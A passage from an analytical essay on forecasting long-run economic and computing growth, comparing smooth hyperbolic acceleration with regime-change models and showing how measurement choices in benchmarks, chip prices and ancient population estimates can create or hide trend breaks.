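The main objection to smooth acceleration is that growth stopped accelerating. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses a different series for world output and gets a B of 0.5 to 0.75, close to Roodman's. But growth fell behind that curve during the twentieth century, and the growth rate has declined over the last fifty years. Extrapolations from earlier periods were also wrong. Extrapolating from data for 1300 to 1950 gives infinite output in the late twentieth century, and using data from the first five centuries CE gives it between 1700 and 2000.

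Defenders reply that falling birth rates broke one link in the feedback loop. More people still produce more ideas, and more ideas still raise output, but extra output no longer leads to more people. Births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

Kremer's fuller model includes this change. Once technology improves faster than population can grow, income per person begins to rise. Above some level of income, families have fewer children and population growth falls. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable*, studies a growth model that also matches the older record of almost flat living standards for thousands of years, followed by a dramatic rise in less than two centuries. Davidson argues that growth theory, combined with the fall in birth rates, can explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth of the leading economies.

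In Roodman's illustrative calculation, if population stops responding to output while capital and education still do, doubling technology eventually raises output only about sixfold. That is less than the 16-fold increase in research spending that each doubling requires, so growth no longer accelerates. The calculation is crude, but it shows how the same theory can imply acceleration before birth rates fell and none afterward.

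AI could restore the link if people can spend output on machines that do the work of researchers and other workers. More output would then add to the workforce without more births. AI Impacts notes that machines able to substitute for human labour might remove the limits that human births set. Ordinary machines have raised output for two centuries without replacing inventors, so the argument holds only if AI can find new ideas as well as produce goods.

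This reply preserves the theory, but it makes the hyperbolic curve a forecast of growth with AI. If birth rates ended the acceleration and only AI would restart it, growth without AI should not accelerate. In the long run, Kremer's model can settle into steady growth tied to population, much as Jones expects. Defenders of smooth acceleration and of steady growth can therefore agree about growth without AI and disagree only about how AI would affect it.

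The case for accelerating growth also depends only partly on the historical data. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls accelerating growth a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the data, while *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* disputes that it fits. Cold Takes argues that even if better data showed that the pattern did not fit, the theoretical case that AI could cause explosive growth would remain, though with less support.

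### What a date of divergence means

The hyperbolic equation must fail before the date at which it predicts infinite output, because it assumes that innovation flows continuously and spreads around the world instantly, while real inventions take years to develop and adopt. In the four-input example, output grows enormously from one generation to the next but remains finite after any number of generations.

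The failure should come well before the date of divergence. With B = 0.55, output doubles every 20 years when divergence is 52 years away, and every 10 years when it is 26 years away. AI Impacts thinks doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility. If the feedback depends on births, it therefore has to weaken decades before the curve diverges, as it did in the 1960s. Feedback through machines could continue for longer, until energy, materials or the time experiments take limited it.

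The way the economy grows must therefore change by the fitted date, but the date is little guide to what the change will be. Growth could level off at today's rate, rise to a much higher one before something stops it, or reverse. When Roodman added natural resources to one of his simulations, rapid growth used them up faster than they were renewed, and output exploded and then collapsed.

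## The case that growth moves through separate regimes

Supporters of separate regimes think the process that produces growth has changed a few times, rather than staying the same throughout the record as it does in models of steady growth or smooth acceleration. In their view, growth ran at a fairly constant rate between those changes, so the latest rate was a good forecast for decades or centuries but a very bad one once the process changed.

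### The break in computing around 1944

Computing is the clearest example. Nordhaus found usable prices and performance figures for 253 devices, from the abacus and mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006. He compared them with a person using pencil and paper, who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80. He measured the earliest machines by their speed of addition, later ones by a formula that also counts memory, and the newest by benchmark tests.

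Between 1850 and 2006, computing speed rose by a factor of 2.05 trillion. The cost of a computation fell by a factor of 7.1 trillion relative to other prices and 73 trillion relative to wages. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 1.7 to 76 trillion.) The fall relative to other prices averaged 19 percent a year as a natural-log rate, but it was far slower than that before 1945 and faster in every decade afterward.

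Nordhaus separated the periods by fitting a line to the logarithm of price for 235 devices and letting its slope change in 1945 and every ten years after that. The table converts his natural-log rates into yearly factors.

| Period | Fall in price (% a year, natural log) | Yearly factor | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6 | 1.006 | more than a century |
| 1945–55 | 45 | 1.57 | 1.5 years |
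| 1955–65 | 43 | 1.53 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | 36 | 1.44 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | 22 | 1.24 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | 74 | 2.10 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61 | 1.84 | 1.1 years |

Computing became about 90 times cheaper in the ten years after 1945, while a forecaster extending the old trend would have expected it to become only 6 percent cheaper. Nordhaus found that 1944 was the single date that best divides the series, though he could not rule out the neighbouring years.

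He warns that the early figures are crude. He collected data on 32 devices from before 1940 and considers the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates of an early machine's speed can differ threefold. But a threefold error spread over fifty years changes the annual growth rate by only about 2 percentage points, while the break raised that rate by about 45 points.

This result conflicts with Kurzweil's curve. His doubling time of three years between 1910 and 1950 implies that speed per dollar rose about 10,000-fold over those forty years, while Nordhaus's regression implies a 12-fold rise, nearly all of it after 1945. If Nordhaus is right, computing was not already accelerating before electronics, and the early section of Kurzweil's smooth curve is wrong.

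After 1945, the yearly gain shrank for forty years and then more than tripled, which doesn't look like smooth acceleration either. Only the changes in 1945 and 1985 are large compared with their standard errors, so the gradual slowing between them is less certain than the two breaks. Nordhaus also compared the typical machine of each decade, which put the slowdown in the 1960s and 1970s, but he could not settle its timing or cause.

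The 1944 break in computing was large, but it had little effect on the wider economy for decades. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1 percent of the American capital stock in 1945 and 2.3 percent in 2000, so the same rate of improvement in computing would have added about a twentieth as much to economic welfare in 1945 as in 2000. Regimes in computing are therefore not evidence of regimes in economic growth, which have to be tested for separately with economic data.

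### Hanson's exponential modes

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so Hanson started from estimates by the economic historian Brad De Long, who converted old population figures into output by assuming that most people lived near subsistence. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson substituted two newer estimates of the early human population. This gave him 54 data points covering two million years.

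He then described output as a sum of exponential terms, each growing at its own constant rate. In such a model, total growth can speed up without anything new happening at that time. Suppose a new sector makes up 1 percent of an economy and grows by 5 percent a year while the rest grows by 1 percent. Total growth is then 1.04 percent, so the new sector barely affects it. After 115 years, the new sector makes up half the economy and total growth is 3 percent.

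Hanson needed four terms for a good fit, but one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, matches no obvious stage of history and seems to serve only to slow the transition from farming to industry. He therefore preferred a second version, which combines three terms using the adjustable power a. A smaller a makes the transition more gradual.

| | Sum of four terms | Three terms, adjustable transitions |
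|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Doubling time, farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Doubling time, unnamed term | 58 years | none |
| Doubling time, industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Farming becomes the largest term | 4700 BC | 4856 BC |
| Industry becomes the largest term | 1903 | 2020 |
| Average error | 1.8% | 1.7% |

The best hyperbolic curve had an average error of 10 percent and reached infinity in 2004. Hanson's versions fit better partly because each has eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbolic curve has about three. Even so, a few constant growth rates can describe the record closely.

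His preferred version is closer to smooth acceleration than it sounds, because it makes the transition to industry a gradual bend rather than a trend break. The best value of a is 2.4 for the start of farming and only 0.094 for industry. With a = 0.094, growth takes about 430 years to go from a tenth to nine tenths of the way between the farming and industrial rates, and the midpoint is 2020.

It also predicts that at the midpoint, world output should have been growing by about 5.5 percent a year and still accelerating, but actual growth between 2000 and 2019 was about 3.6 percent. The four-term sum, which levels off at a doubling time of 15 years, implies about 4.5 percent, which is closer but still too high. The recent slowdown is therefore a problem for Hanson's modes as well as for hyperbolic curves.

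Hanson tested both versions by fitting them only to data from before 1900. The four-term sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and output actually grew 37-fold. The preferred version predicted 22-fold growth because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the model estimates growth rates better than dates.

### Extrapolating to the next regime

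To forecast the next regime, Hanson assumed that it would speed up growth by about as much as earlier ones had. In his preferred version, output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under foraging, and doubles about 145 times as fast under industry as under farming. Output under foraging, in turn, doubled about 150 times as fast as the size of the largest animal brains, which doubled every 34 million years. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next regime.

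The close agreement between the ratios is misleading. Only two of them come from world output, and Hanson concedes that brain growth is not obviously comparable. The four-term sum fits the same data almost as well, but it splits the move from farming to industry into two smaller steps. Extrapolating from all its steps gives a next doubling time of between 18 days and 4 years.

The date is even less certain. Output grew about 480-fold because of foraging and 190-fold because of farming. If industry gives way to a faster regime after a similar amount of growth, that regime should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson also measured how much each term grew while it was the largest, which moves the date to 2067 or 2075.

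His published forecasts also changed. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to a mailing list, Hanson (1998) expected the economy's doubling time in the next regime to be between one month and four years. By May 2000 his estimate was about two weeks. Later that year Hanson (2000) asked whether such a long record could justify high stock prices better than the last century of data could. In the abstract of that version, he calls the evidence weak and gives a doubling time of "days, not years". A reader of his blog, Overcoming Bias, objected that a change "within a century or so" is hardly a prediction, since most people who heard it would be dead before anyone could call it wrong.

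Two transitions are too few to estimate how much the speed-up varies from one to the next. Hanson's model supports the claim that growth has changed regime before and could do so again, but it gives very little support to a doubling time of two weeks.

### A one-time transition or continuous acceleration

Hanson assumed separate growth modes and fitted them. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel instead asked whether the record fits a late break better than continuous acceleration. Nobody disputes that growth rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution. Under Kremer's theory, growth should also have been rising throughout the farming era, because the population was growing, but a one-time transition does not require that. Choosing between the two explanations therefore depends on evidence from before the industrial revolution.

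Garfinkel thinks this evidence is too poor to show the earlier rise. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in an older book. When he fitted the growth equation to population data up to 1700, B came out between about −0.2 and 0.5, so the data were consistent with steady exponential growth (B = 0). He also looked at archaeological studies that estimate past populations from radiocarbon dates. In several regions, these show a burst of growth rather than a gradual increase in the growth rate, and the researchers often link the burst to the arrival of intensive farming.

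He also doubts the mechanism in Kremer's model. With newer data on one of its quantities, the model may not produce hyperbolic growth at all. He suspects that much pre-industrial growth came from clearing land and spreading known crops and animals, and that new ideas contributed less than Kremer assumed. He concludes that a one-time transition fits the record at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend.

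Roodman replied in the comments that Garfinkel had mostly tested B = 1. Rejecting it doesn't rule out a smaller positive B, such as Roodman's own estimate of 0.55. Garfinkel called this "a completely valid criticism". His regression up to 1700 doesn't settle the matter either. The range includes zero, but its upper end is close to Roodman's estimate. (Incomes hardly rose before 1700, so population is a reasonable stand-in for output.)

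Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who also commented on the post, tried a simpler comparison. If the population grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, growth at the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if the population only doubled between 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth, which is much more plausible. The evidence for acceleration during the farming era thus depends heavily on the population in the year 1, and Christiano agreed that historians could easily be wrong about that by a factor of 1.5 or more.

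He still preferred continuous acceleration. He argued that growth clearly kept accelerating after 1500, the period with the best data, and that a series of three exponentials fits that period terribly, even though its extra adjustable parameters should help it fit better. A smooth process with random shocks also produces regional bursts, and a researcher who looks for a cause afterwards will usually find one.

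Garfinkel answered that the transition to industry need not follow a sum of exponentials, especially since new methods spread unevenly between countries. Population figures for 1500 to 1800 are still guesses for much of the world. Potatoes and maize also arrived from the Americas in this period, a one-off event that probably raised populations elsewhere. This reply is fair, but a regime theory that allows the transition to take any shape is hard to refute with data from the transition.

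By the end of the exchange, the two sides were closer on forecasts than on history. Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, as his model's poor prediction of 1820 suggested. But he pointed out that this doesn't rule out a singularity. If each new regime is a hundred times faster than the last, the regimes after the next one could follow within days. Garfinkel, who draws weaker conclusions from history, still thought that two past accelerations made at least one more over 50 percent likely.

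They differ more on how soon to expect it. Christiano expects accelerations to depend on how many times output has doubled, while Garfinkel's regressions give every year of history the same weight. Output took about nine centuries to double under farming and now takes about twenty years. If the chance of a new regime depends on doublings, it is as high over a century at today's growth rate as it was over several thousand years of farming, but if it depends on years, another transition this century is unlikely.

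### Dating the start of modern growth

If growth moves through separate regimes, it should be possible to date when a new one began. The break in computing falls within a few years of 1944, but the start of modern economic growth is much harder to date.

Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, argues that total factor productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. A yearly gain of 2 is 2 percent growth when productivity is 100, but only 1 percent when it is 200. The growth rate therefore falls within each regime and rises again only when a break increases the yearly gain. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that professional forecasts of productivity also follow this additive pattern.

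A forecaster who trusts Hanson's modes expects the current percentage growth rate to last until the next break, while one who trusts Philippon expects it to decline. According to The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, Philippon suggests treating breaks as random, with a 0.5 to 1 percent chance each year. At those odds, the chance of at least one in the next fifty years is between 22 and 39 percent. These breaks change the size of the yearly gain, but they are much smaller than Hanson's, and none of them made growth a hundred times faster.

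The Roots of Progress argues that random breaks are an unsatisfying explanation for long-run growth, because that growth has probably been super-exponential. Random breaks would produce this pattern only if they became larger or more frequent over time, and that trend would itself need an explanation.

If Philippon's first date is right, faster productivity growth began well before railways or coal-powered industry. In Hanson's four-term sum, the 58-year term takes over in 1730 and the industry term in 1903, while his preferred version puts the midpoint in 2020. These models measure different things, and productivity in the leading economies can rise long before world output does. Still, dates spread over more than three centuries suggest a drawn-out change, possibly in several steps, rather than a single break.

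### Causes, and whether anyone could have seen them coming

Roodman says that people hardly foresaw the farming and industrial revolutions and named them only afterwards. But a new regime can show signs before it changes total growth. According to Hanson, populations that lived on domesticated plants and animals grew exponentially for several thousand years before farming dominated. Someone who counted farmers separately could have seen that they were on course to outnumber foragers.

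Hanson suggests science as a possible cause of the shift to industrial growth. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. World output reached a similar doubling time only in the twentieth century. Hanson calls this weak evidence, and it also relies on hindsight. Many things grow faster than the economy for a while, but he notes that almost all of them slow down once the economy's size limits them. An observer in 1750 could not have known that journals would be an exception.

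Economic historians offer more specific explanations. In one by Robert Allen, which Garfinkel summarizes, expanding trade made English wages unusually high. England also had cheap coal, so machines that saved labour by burning fuel became profitable there first. More people worked in trade and manufacturing, which encouraged literacy and numeracy, and the resulting inventions made further research worthwhile. This could explain a sudden shift, since each step made the next one easier.

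Garfinkel adds other differences between farming and industrial economies, such as the speed of transport, the legal system and attitudes to commerce. Christiano objected that a longer list makes a sudden change less likely. If many independent causes each raise growth a little at different times, growth rises gradually. The list supports a break only if something made the causes happen at about the same time, as Allen's chain of events might have done.

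According to Hanson, faster regimes didn't come earlier because they need an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology. Such thresholds would account for the long flat steps in his graph of growth rates. The explanation would not have helped anyone forecast, because nobody knows where the next threshold is until the economy has crossed it.

The history of computing shows that knowing about a technology in advance can be of little help in forecasting its progress. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in the nineteenth century but never built one, and even by the 1930s mechanical calculators were only about ten times as fast as a skilled clerk. Within a few years around the Second World War, engineers combined relays, vacuum tubes and stored programs. An expert in 1935 might have considered an electronic computer possible, but had no reason from past prices to expect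 that the price of computing would soon start halving every year and a half.

The second acceleration, which began in 1985, was not caused by a comparable invention. Nordhaus notes that computers kept the basic design of 1946 and used processors descended from Intel's first microprocessor of 1971. He cites economists who credit competition between makers of rival computer platforms. A forecaster watching only for new kinds of technology would have missed this break. Nordhaus found no explanation for the earlier slowdown even decades later, so a forecaster at the time had little chance of predicting how long it would last.

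Christiano's example of a future regime is a part of the economy, automated by AI, that doubles in size every one to two years. At 1 percent of the economy, it would add about half a percentage point to annual growth, which ordinary fluctuations can hide. Three to seven years later, it would make up 10 percent and add about 5 points, and a year or two after that about 10. Figures for total output would therefore give only a few years' warning, while figures for the automated sector alone could show the rapid growth much earlier.

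## How measurement can create or hide a break

Nordhaus finds a break in computing growth around 1944, which is also about where his data switch from one way of measuring machines to another. The break may still be real, but the same doubt applies to every long growth record. No single test suits both a mechanical calculator and a modern server, and nobody counted the world's population in the year 1, so researchers have to join different measures, and a join can look like a change in growth.

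### Chaining tests into one index

Nordhaus sets the speed of a person with pencil and paper at 1. For machines up to about 1944, he compares addition times. From then until the 1970s, he uses a formula by Kenneth Knight of RAND. It gives a higher score to machines with more memory and longer numbers, and a lower score to those that take more time to calculate and to move data in and out. For some machines up to the 1980s, he uses millions of instructions per second. For recent computers, he relies on benchmark suites such as SPEC, which time a machine on programs that compress files, play chess or simulate the weather.

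Scores from two tests can be linked if the same machine has run both. Coyle and Hampton use a Cisco server that scored 9.86 on the 2017 version of one SPEC test and 83 on the 2006 version. They divide every 2017 score by 9.86 and multiply it by 83, so a machine that scored 19.72 gets 166. This preserves the ratios between the 2017 scores but makes their level depend on one server. If that server suited the newer programs 10 percent better than other machines did, every later machine would appear about 9 percent too slow. SPEC warns that no formula converts results from its 2000 version into 2006 results.

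A bad join between two measures shifts the level once, producing a jump. The new measure would produce a trend break only if it included something that grows at a different rate. Knight's formula includes memory, which grew quickly. But Nordhaus also compared his index with addition times alone for machines from 1900 to 1978, and the two improved at nearly the same rate. The break is also far too big for a bad join to explain, since the median machine went from 18 times manual speed in 1900–39 to 118,000 times in the 1950s.

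Nordhaus also checked the chained index by comparing a 1.7-gigahertz Dell computer directly with manual calculation. The Dell did a trillion additions of five-digit numbers in 315 seconds and 100 billion multiplications of three-digit numbers in 60 seconds. He put these times into a formula by Hans Moravec, which also accounts for memory and word length, and got 4.7 × 10^11 times manual speed. The chained index gives 4.1 × 10^11 for the same machine. Spread over 150 years, the difference is less than 0.1 percentage points of growth a year.

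The check depends somewhat on Moravec's formula. Judged by calculation times alone, the Dell was only about 46 billion times as fast as a person, so the other factor of ten must come from the formula's credit for memory and word length. Removing that credit would lower average growth since 1850 by only about 1.5 percentage points a year. The bigger limitation is that errors in the middle of the chain can cancel. If the index overstated growth in the 1950s and understated it in the 1980s, the total could still be right even if the breaks were wrong.

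The changing tasks may also bias the series. Early calculators could add but could not do most of what SPEC tests, so an index based on today's tasks would show an even larger fall in cost. Nordhaus therefore thinks his figures understate progress, if anything. A steady bias would not affect the dates of breaks, but new abilities may well have arrived in bursts that the index does not capture.

### Benchmarks that disagree

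Nordhaus found that two test suites gave different growth rates for the same 30 personal computers. Between December 1998 and November 1999, performance per dollar rose at a natural-log rate of 38 percent a year on SYSmark98 and 24 percent on WorldBench. Eleven months is a short period and both rates are very uncertain, but the publishers could not explain the gap. A researcher who switched from WorldBench to SYSmark98 would have reported an acceleration of 14 percentage points from the change of test alone. The slowdown in Nordhaus's series after 1995 is about that size, so it could easily come from the tests. The changes in 1945 and 1985, of 45 and 53 points, are much harder to explain that way.

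Whether processor improvement slowed or accelerated after 2005 depends on the test. SPEC publishes "speed" scores, based on the time a machine takes to finish one task, and "rate" scores, based on how many tasks it completes in a given time. On whole-number arithmetic, Coyle and Hampton's estimates have both improving by about a third a year before 2005. Over the next decade, speed improved by about 17 percent a year and rate by 42 percent. Chip makers were adding cores, which help a data centre running many jobs much more than they help a person waiting for one calculation.

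### Where researchers let the slope change

In their main estimates, Coyle and Hampton fit a line to the logarithm of the cost of computation and let its slope change only at dates they choose, known as knots. They put one knot at 2005, because Dennard scaling had ended around 2004, and another at 2015 to make the periods roughly equal in length. They also report a version with three knots, placed according to how the data points are spread over time.

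The results are labeled as percentages, but they are base-10 logarithmic rates multiplied by 100. A rate of 19.5 means that a dollar buys 10^0.195, or 1.57, times as much computation as it did a year earlier. The table shows the average of the four processor benchmarks.

| Knots | Period | Their figure | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 and 2015 | 2000–2005 | 19.5 | 1.57 |
| | 2005–2015 | 9.0 | 1.23 |
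| | 2015–2022 | 1.4 | 1.03 |
| 2006, 2013 and 2017 | 2000–2006 | 15.0 | 1.41 |
| | 2006–2013 | 12.5 | 1.33 |
| | 2013–2017 | −2.0 | 0.96 |
| | 2017–2022 | 6.4 | 1.16 |

In both versions, cost falls about 100-fold between 2000 and 2022. But the first shows a sharp slowdown in 2005 and near-stagnation after 2015, while the second shows only a slight slowdown in 2006, then a stall and a partial recovery. A forecaster who extended the last slope of the first version would expect cost to take about 21 years to halve. With the second version, it would take less than five. (The alternative knots don't rescue the old trend, since growth after 2017 is still well below its rate before 2013.)

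The near-stagnation also depends heavily on one benchmark. On single tasks that use floating-point numbers, which scientific software needs, cost rose by about 15 percent a year after 2015. Leaving that benchmark out raises the average from 1.4 to 3.9, a yearly factor of 1.09. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and similar uses may have pushed up the price of chips that do this work well, and that pandemic shortages may have added to the increase. If so, part of the break was in the chip market rather than in engineering. They find a similar effect in the opposite direction for cloud computing, where British prices fell fastest around late 2013, when new competition arrived.

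Averaging over a long period, by contrast, hides breaks. AI Impacts' estimate for the 1980s and 1990s is equivalent to a natural-log rate of 58 percent a year. Nordhaus's figures average to the same rate over those two decades, even though his rate more than tripled in 1985, which was one of the two largest breaks in the series.

### Adding graphics chips

Since around 2010, people have increasingly used graphics chips for machine learning because they do many calculations at once. Coyle and Hampton had no data on how much computing runs on each kind of chip, so they tried three assumptions. In the first two, graphics chips do 1 percent of computing in 2006, and that share grows by 10 or 30 percent a year. In the third, it follows their share in a list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers.

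For 2015 to 2022, the combined figure is 1.9 with slow adoption, 5.9 with the supercomputer shares and 8.3 with fast adoption. The corresponding yearly factors are 1.04, 1.15 and 1.21. With fast adoption, there is hardly any slowdown from the previous decade's 9.0, so the evidence for a break in 2015 depends on a share that nobody has measured.

The 8.3 figure is higher than the figure for either processors (1.4) or graphics chips (8.1). This can happen when computing shifts to the cheaper kind of chip. Suppose a unit of computation costs $10 on a processor and $2 on a graphics chip. If the graphics chips' share of computation rises from 10 to 50 percent, the average cost falls from $9.20 to $6 even though neither price has changed. Users who can switch do save that money, but the extra decline ends once they have switched. A forecaster who extends the 8.3 figure assumes that either the switching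 will continue or the chips will start improving faster.

### Official prices and performance

Statistical agencies publish price indexes for computers, and economists use them to calculate growth in real output. If an index understates a fall in prices, the output figures understate growth too. Official indexes often adjust for quality by estimating what buyers pay for features such as memory. Nordhaus objects that features are inputs and don't measure how fast the computer works.

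From 1990 to 2004, the official American index for personal computers fell at a natural-log rate of 29 percent a year relative to other prices, while Nordhaus's cost of computation fell by about 58 percent a year from 1990 to 2002. Part of this gap arises because buyers pay for more than computation. In late 2005, an $809 Dell contained a $218 processor, and the rest of the price covered parts such as the disk, the case and the software. But in Nordhaus's worked example, removing these extras only increases the rate of decline from 45 to 48 percent a year.

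Official figures can also hide a change of slope. The official chip index that Coyle and Hampton use shows only a gentle slowdown, falling on their base-10 scale by 2.6 a year in 2000–2005, 2.2 in 2005–2015 and 1.4 afterward. But it is not a close match for processors, because it covers "other" semiconductor devices, including parts such as wafers and heat sinks. Nordhaus lists a broader official semiconductor index, which fell at a natural-log rate of about 50 percent a year between 1990 and 2004.

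One suggested explanation for the productivity slowdown of the mid-2000s is that statisticians missed progress in computing. Coyle and Hampton's figures make that less likely. The gap between their index and the official one was about 17 points before 2005, 7 points in the next decade, and at most about 7 after that, even with fast adoption of graphics chips. Correcting the official prices would therefore raise the computer industry's growth most before 2005, making its later slowdown larger. But David Byrne and two colleagues, whom Coyle and Hampton cite, measured chip output by counting transistors and found both a smaller boom in the 1990s and a smaller slowdown from the late 2000s.

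### Record machines and typical ones

Some long series, including the six that Nagy's team studied, cover only the best technology available at each date. Such a series can't fall, and it may grow at a different rate from the performance of the technology most people use. For example, the speed of the fastest supercomputer rose by 87 percent a year between 1993 and 2006, while the speed of the median machine in Nordhaus's sample rose by about 44 percent a year between the 1990s and 2000–06.

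The record-holding supercomputer of 2006 had 131,072 processors, so the record depended on budgets as well as on better chips. Nordhaus also suspects that its builders tuned it to the benchmark. Supercomputers also provide less speed for the money. One on sale in 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of speed as a Dell from 2004. Falling prices would account for a factor of about three over those two years, and buyers paid the remaining tenfold premium to have so much speed in one machine.

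### What AI chips cost now, and how many there are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates how much performance the average dollar spent on AI chips buys. For each quarter, it divides the combined peak performance of the chips sold by the money spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar rose by 49 percent a year (90 percent confidence interval: 36 to 66 percent), doubling every 1.7 years. Google's TPU v6e had the highest performance per dollar, about two and a half times that of the average purchase at the end of 2025, but Epoch prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which raises its figure.

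Performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A trend fitted to twelve quarters with one such changeover could be badly off, but a longer comparison gives the same growth rate. From Nvidia's P100 in 2016 to its GB300 nine years later, performance per dollar rose about 37-fold, or 49 percent a year.

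Charting Coyle and Hampton's rate for graphics chips after 2015, equivalent to 21 percent a year, alongside the 49 percent from Epoch's new series would create an upward break around 2023 that may owe more to the change of method than to the chips. Epoch's own earlier figure, in Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (2024), was also much lower than its new one. The new series weights chips by spending, includes custom chips from Google and Amazon, and counts low-precision arithmetic, which stores each number in fewer bits and runs faster. Coyle and Hampton measured 32-bit arithmetic, as does Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which warns that modern AI training typically uses lower precision and that purchase prices leave out electricity and cooling.

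Total capacity is growing much faster than price-performance. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The two rates differ because buyers are also spending more:

growth in computing power bought = growth in performance per dollar × growth in spending

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates imply that chip sales grew 1.63-fold, from about $120 billion in 2024 to $196 billion in 2025. A dollar bought 1.91 times as much performance in 2025 as in 2024, so the computing power sold grew about 3.1-fold. Epoch AI separately estimates that newly installed computing power grew 2.7-fold. If budgets stopped growing, chips could still improve, but the computing power sold each year would grow only as fast as performance per dollar. A forecaster who treats growth in computing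 power as technical progress is therefore also making an assumption about future spending.

Epoch AI estimates that the total stock of AI computing capacity has grown by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, faster than recent growth in chip sales. The stock responds slowly to a change in sales, so a sudden drop in sales growth appears on a chart of the stock as a bend lasting several years. For example, if the stock starts at 1 unit, sales are 6 units the next year, and sales then grow 2.5-fold a year, the stock grows sevenfold in the first year and then by factors of 3.1, 2.7 and 2.6.

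Two other measures show different growth rates. Epoch AI reports that the record for the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold. Epoch AI finds some sign that growth in the sales figures is slowing further, but the change is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

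### Populations nobody counted

Researchers who doubt an old computing figure can sometimes run the old test on a new machine. They can't do anything similar for the ancient economy, where output is calculated by multiplying an estimated population by an estimated income per person.

Historians build the population figures region by region. In a few places, such as Han China, official household counts survive, though historians still have to judge how many people the officials missed. Elsewhere they may multiply the area of settled land by an assumed density, and for foragers they can use the densities of more recent foraging peoples. One wrong density can skew a whole region's estimates for centuries, so the errors at neighbouring dates tend to go in the same direction.

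Archaeologists also estimate past populations by counting radiocarbon-dated remains, on the assumption that more people leave more behind. Older remains have had longer to decay, which makes early populations look too small and later growth too fast. Radiocarbon years also don't match calendar years evenly, so dates can bunch together and look like a burst of population growth. Researchers try to correct for both problems. Garfinkel cites regional bursts as evidence against smooth acceleration, but the strength of that evidence depends on how well the corrections work.

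Income is even less certain. De Long assumes that most people lived near subsistence, so his early output estimates grow about as fast as population and add little evidence beyond the population figures. This assumption can also create a jump in the series. Suppose incomes doubled between 1000 and 1700, growing by 0.1 percent a year. A series that holds income constant until 1700 and then switches to better records would show the whole doubling at the switch.

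Filling the gaps between estimates can also hide a break. Imagine that historians put the population at 100 million in year 0, 200 million in year 1000 and 400 million in year 2000. Growth at a constant 0.07 percent a year fits all three. If someone uses that rate to fill in every century, the chart shows 21 points that fit constant growth, but only three are estimates. If the population had grown 1 percent a year for a century between two of those estimates and then collapsed back to the trend, the chart would not show it.

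The same three numbers can also produce breaks. If someone fills the gaps by adding the same number of people each year instead of the same percentage, growth falls from 0.1 to 0.05 percent a year over the first thousand years, then suddenly doubles in year 1000. And if a historian puts the middle estimate at 150 million when it should be 200 million, an error of a quarter, steady growth appears to accelerate from 0.04 to 0.10 percent a year.

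Population growth looks smooth in the ancient record and dramatic in the modern one partly because the estimates get closer together toward the present. A hundred years of 1 percent growth multiplies a population by 2.7. If the estimates on either side of that burst are a century apart, it is obvious, but if they are 5,000 years apart, it adds only 0.02 percentage points to the average annual growth rate.

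These problems weaken one of Kremer's defences. Random errors would blur the link between population and growth, as he says. But if someone fills a gap in the data by assuming that growth rises steadily toward the present, a later test will find that pattern. And the early figures that Garfinkel traced to a single paragraph should count as roughly one observation, however many dates they cover.

None of this casts doubt on the acceleration into modern growth. If a population estimate is wrong by a factor of two, average growth over a thousand years changes by only 0.07 percentage points a year, while modern economies have grown by 2 percent a year or more. But in Kremer's data, population growth after the year 1 was only 0.06 percent a year. Plausible errors for the farming era are therefore as large as the growth rates, and we need those growth rates to tell a smooth acceleration from a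 one-time transition.

### Checks for any growth chart

Most of these problems are visible to a reader who has the notes to a chart as well as the picture:

- Convert every rate to a yearly factor. "Nine percent" can mean 1.09, 1.094 or 1.23, depending on the logarithm.
- Count the independent estimates, not the dots. Interpolated points should be removed before anyone fits a curve.
- See whether the source or the test changes near the break. If it does, look for one measure that covers both sides, even a crude one such as addition time.
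- Move the knots by two or three years, and drop each component in turn. A break that disappears is weak evidence for a forecast.
- Find out whether the line follows the best machine, the average purchase or everything in use, and whether that changes partway along.
- If the series involves money, separate technical performance from prices and spending. A new competitor or a larger budget can bend the line without any change in the technology.
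- Change the shakiest early number by its plausible error and recalculate growth on both sides of it. For the population in the year 1, a factor of 1.5 is a reasonable test.

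## Statistical tests for trend breaks and jumps

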